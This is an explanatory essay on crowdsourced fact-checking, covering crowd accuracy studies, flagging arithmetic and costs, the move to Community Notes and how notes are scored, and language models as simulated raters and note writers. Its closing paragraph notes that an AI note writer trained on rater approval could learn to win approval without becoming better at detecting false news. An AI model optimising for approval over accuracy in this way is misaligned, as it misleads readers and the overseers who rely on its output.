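Selection and preparation of this kind can matter. La Barbera and colleagues reran two studies in which crowds had done poorly, using a better recruitment platform and a redesigned task, and agreement with experts rose significantly. They changed several things at once, though, and did not try to find out which change was responsible.

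In Tucker's study, choosing people with high political knowledge barely improved the votes, and paying for correct answers made almost no difference. These results count against the idea that his respondents were simply too ignorant or careless. But neither test examined the effect of practice with rating tasks, clearer instructions or a better-designed page. No one has compared Tucker's and Resnick's ways of recruiting and preparing a crowd on the same fresh articles.

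## What does this mean for moderating content at scale?

In the 2021 press release from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Tucker said that crowdsourced fact-checking provides "genuine information" that platforms might find uses for, but that it "must be part of a far larger toolkit". Godel and colleagues think a crowd is unlikely to replace journalists, though it could be one stage in a longer process. Allen and colleagues got much better results from crowds, but in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* they too recommend combining crowds with experts and machine learning.

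### Nine false alarms for every hit

Tucker's best classifiers were 68 percent accurate, which is risky for automatic action when false articles are rare. In a hypothetical example, a platform checks 10,000 articles, of which 500 are false, and judges 68 percent of each kind correctly. (The equal rates are an assumption.)

| | False articles | Sound articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 340 | 3,040 | 3,380 |
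| Not flagged | 160 | 6,460 | 6,620 |

Only one in ten flagged articles is false, so if the platform removed everything it flagged, it would take down about nine sound articles for each false one.

A professional working at the same speed would not do much better. At 72.8 percent accuracy, the study's professional benchmark, one flag in eight would be right. Most flags would be wrong mainly because false articles are rare, and an extra five points of accuracy does little to offset that. For half the flags to be right, the platform could wrongly flag only 340 sound articles, or 3.6 percent of them instead of 32 percent.

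Starting with articles that are already suspect helps far more. If 4,000 of the 10,000 articles were false, as might happen on sites with a poor record, 59 percent of the flags would be correct, with accuracy still at 68 percent.

### Uses and costs

Facebook's Community Review used paid crowd workers to find suspect items and send them to outside fact-checkers, who made the final decision. In the example above, fact-checkers would read 3,380 articles instead of 10,000 and still see 340 of the 500 false ones. A true article flagged by mistake would waste some of their time, but its publisher would not lose readers. Resnick and colleagues think cheap ratings from small crowds are probably good enough for choosing which articles fact-checkers should review.

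Tucker and colleagues would require raters to search for evidence if the platform acted before the fact-checkers had finished, for example by showing an article to fewer people in the meantime. Allen and colleagues suggest lowering each article's reach in proportion to its crowd rating, with no cutoff between true and false. A small error in the rating then reduces a publisher's reach only slightly. Fewer people also see a false story in the first place, which matters because repetition makes false claims seem more true.

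Crowd ratings could also train classifiers. Allen and colleagues hope this would help them handle new topics, for which older training data is outdated. But a classifier trained on a crowd's mistakes may repeat them.

Resnick and colleagues prefer to use crowds as citizen juries, which would hear appeals and provide labels for public reports on a platform's performance. I think this fits Tucker's results best, because an appeal can wait for more evidence.

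 With fewer cases to judge, the platform could also afford to pay jurors for research and discussion.

Allen and colleagues put the cost of having ten people rate only an article's headline and opening sentence at about $0.90. Resnick and colleagues paid $0.50 per rating without research and $1 with it. They estimate that matching one journalist would cost $5.50 with eleven raters who do no research, or $4 with four who do. In their main results, eight raters without research are enough, which would also cost $4. Either way, having raters do research costs the platform no more, because it needs fewer of them.

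Rating 10,000 articles would therefore cost between $9,000 and $55,000. Resnick and colleagues consider prices like theirs unsustainable for rating even a tiny fraction of all posts. They think the method could work if a platform rated each news link once, no matter how many posts shared it.

### What the platforms adopted

The large platforms mostly chose volunteers. Twitter, now X, launched Birdwatch as a pilot in January 2021 and renamed it Community Notes in 2022. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Notes that score high enough appear under the post for everyone. YouTube began testing a similar system in June 2024, and TikTok launched its version, Footnotes, in April 2025, according to *Trust the crowd* (Vu and Saling, 2026).

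Meta went further and ended its eight-year programme with professional fact-checkers in the United States, as Sanders and Catalanello (2025) reported on 7 January 2025 in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the programme had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", as Hammer (2025) reported in *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*. Conservatives had long wanted such a change. Donald Trump, then president-elect, said his threats against Zuckerberg were "probably" the reason, according to Chan, Ortutay and Riccardi (2025) in *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes*.

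Meta also changed what happened to misleading posts. It used to stop its algorithms from promoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. It did not do this for posts with community notes, according to a review by Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*.

Community Review used the crowd to find content for journalists to check. Meta's new system replaces them with the crowd, though Godel and colleagues had warned against expecting a crowd to do journalists' work. Volunteers who write notes still depend on professional fact-checks, particularly for complex claims that require interviews or expert knowledge, and will have less to cite if fewer are published.

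### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the model that predicts these ratings:

rating = μ + h + i + f × g

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, h is how generous the rater tends to be, i is how helpful the note is to people in general, f is the rater's viewpoint, and g is the note's slant. The algorithm has no data on raters' politics. It estimates all these values from the ratings by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values of h, i, f and g. In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, a note appears publicly if i is at least 0.4.

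Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of 1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. The baseline is 0.2, and everyone is equally generous, so h is 0. All 80 rate a note helpful and all 20 rate it not helpful, for an average of 0.8. If we leave out the penalty, the model fits these ratings exactly when 0.2 + i + g = 1 for the first group and 0.2 + i − g = 0 for the second. This gives g = 0.5 and i = 0.3, so the note stays hidden.

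Half of each group rates another note "helpful" and the other half rates it "somewhat helpful". The average rating is lower, at 0.75, but the note has no slant, so i is 0.55 and the note appears.

The penalty pulls i towards zero, most strongly when a note has few ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), of X's Community Notes team, say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

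Community Notes volunteers do a very different job from the crowds in Tucker's study. Tucker's team paid its respondents, assigned them articles, and counted a verdict on every article. Community Notes volunteers choose what to write about and rate, and they judge whether a note is helpful, not whether an article is true. If they don't agree, the post gets no note. Only 10.4 percent of human-written notes with enough ratings or a final status are displayed. The displayed notes could therefore be very accurate even if most misleading posts had no note.

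The formula also corrects only for disagreements that follow people's usual viewpoints. If both sides believe the same false story, they can approve a bad note or reject a good one.

Since September 2022, X has also scored raters on whether they agree with a note's final result, and new contributors need a high enough score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent after the change. They argue that people began to anticipate the majority's answer, which would weaken the independence that makes crowds useful. But Community Notes expanded in October 2022, just as their "after" period began, so newcomers could explain part of the shift. Longer-standing raters changed more than new ones, which supports Alimohammadi and colleagues' explanation. However, an improvement such as less partisan rating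 would look similar in these data.

### Accurate notes that arrive late

Miller and colleagues report that a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. This is encouraging, but the study covers one heavily studied topic and leaves out misleading posts that never got a note.

The best evidence on how fact-checking notes affect the spread of posts comes from Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. They matched posts that displayed a note with similar posts that didn't, and compared how reposting changed in each group around the time the note appeared. The main analysis covered 40,900 posts. Notes cut later reposts by 61.2 percent on average, with smaller effects for political posts and posts from influential accounts. The study was not a randomised experiment,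 but reposting trends in the two groups did not differ meaningfully before the notes appeared.

Most of the reposting happened before the notes appeared. Posts with notes got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours, on average, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. Notes therefore reduced an average post's reposts over the 36 hours by only 14.9 percent. According to the researchers' simulation, the reduction would have been 52.3 percent if every note had appeared two hours after the post. These figures cover only posts that eventually displayed a note, so the effect on all misleading posts must be smaller.

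On this timescale, even the 72 hours that Tucker's team allowed would be far too long for a post on X, although news articles may spread for longer.

It is less clear whether notes are faster than professional fact-checks. Augenstein and colleagues cite one study in which the crowd was faster in less than 6 percent of cases, while Miller and colleagues cite another that found the crowd was faster. Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark* points out that notes usually took longer to reach viral posts than Meta's fact-checks did, because gathering votes from people with different views takes many hours.

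Once people see a correction, its source may matter little. Vu and Saling showed 102 people false claims about homelessness, followed by either a community note or a Reuters fact-check. Average confidence in the claims fell from 55.0 to 47.4 percent with notes and from 55.4 to 49.2 percent with Reuters. These declines did not differ significantly, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Vu and Saling also wrote both kinds of correction themselves, so the experiment tested how people respond to the format rather than how well a crowd checks facts.

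### Language models as a crowd

Unlike Tucker's classifiers, language models can search for evidence and assess a claim without human raters. They can also simulate a crowd of raters.

In *Assessing the Potential of Generative Agents in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), Costabile, Orlando and colleagues gave 50 simulated people the ages, politics and other traits of a real crowd. Ten of them judged each of 70 statements. When the simulated crowd ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, it got 67 statements right on a true-or-false scale, while the human crowd got 62. Simulated crowds running on two other small models got 62 and 63.

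The statements dated from 2022 and professionals had already checked them, so the answers could have been in the models' training data. The simulated people also chose their evidence from web pages that the human participants had found. A lead of five statements out of 70 could also be due to chance.

The simulated people also agreed with one another far more than real people did: on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the Llama crowd scored 0.88 and the humans 0.15. Fifty copies of one model with different biographies are more like one rater than fifty, so adding more copies can do little to correct a mistake they share.

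Testing models on newer claims does not fully prevent them from relying on remembered answers. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examines claims that fact-checkers covered after the models' training data ended. Models could still judge some of these claims from older facts, such as those about a historical event or an established policy. *LiveFact* (2026), a test of fake-news detection that takes time into account, uses a language model to write true claims from recent news reports. These claims are new, but they may be easier or harder to judge than the popular stories that Tucker's team collected.

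### Language models as note writers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI note writers, while human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Researchers can therefore test these writers on live posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

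Thirteen percent of the AI notes reached the public, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. But the AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. In a stricter comparison limited to people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had significantly higher helpfulness scores but were not significantly more likely to qualify for display.

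By June 2026, AI was writing most of the notes that X displayed. Miller and colleagues report that the company's own Community Writer produced 52 percent of them that month. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. AI also reached posts that people had left alone, as 42 percent of posts with a displayed note had only AI-written notes. Across all writers, the number of notes displayed per day rose by 86 percent in the year after X began allowing AI writers.

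Faster writing removes only part of the delay, since people must still rate each note. The Community Writer saves raters some time by deleting notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. As a result, it produced more than half of the displayed notes while using 22 percent of all ratings.

Both field tests used live posts, which are closer to Tucker's conditions than old statements are, although a new post can repeat an old rumour. Both measured success by whether raters found the notes helpful, not by professional fact-checkers' verdicts, and X also trains its note-writing model on what raters have liked before. A model could get better at winning raters' approval without getting better at spotting false news, especially on new stories that raters misjudge.
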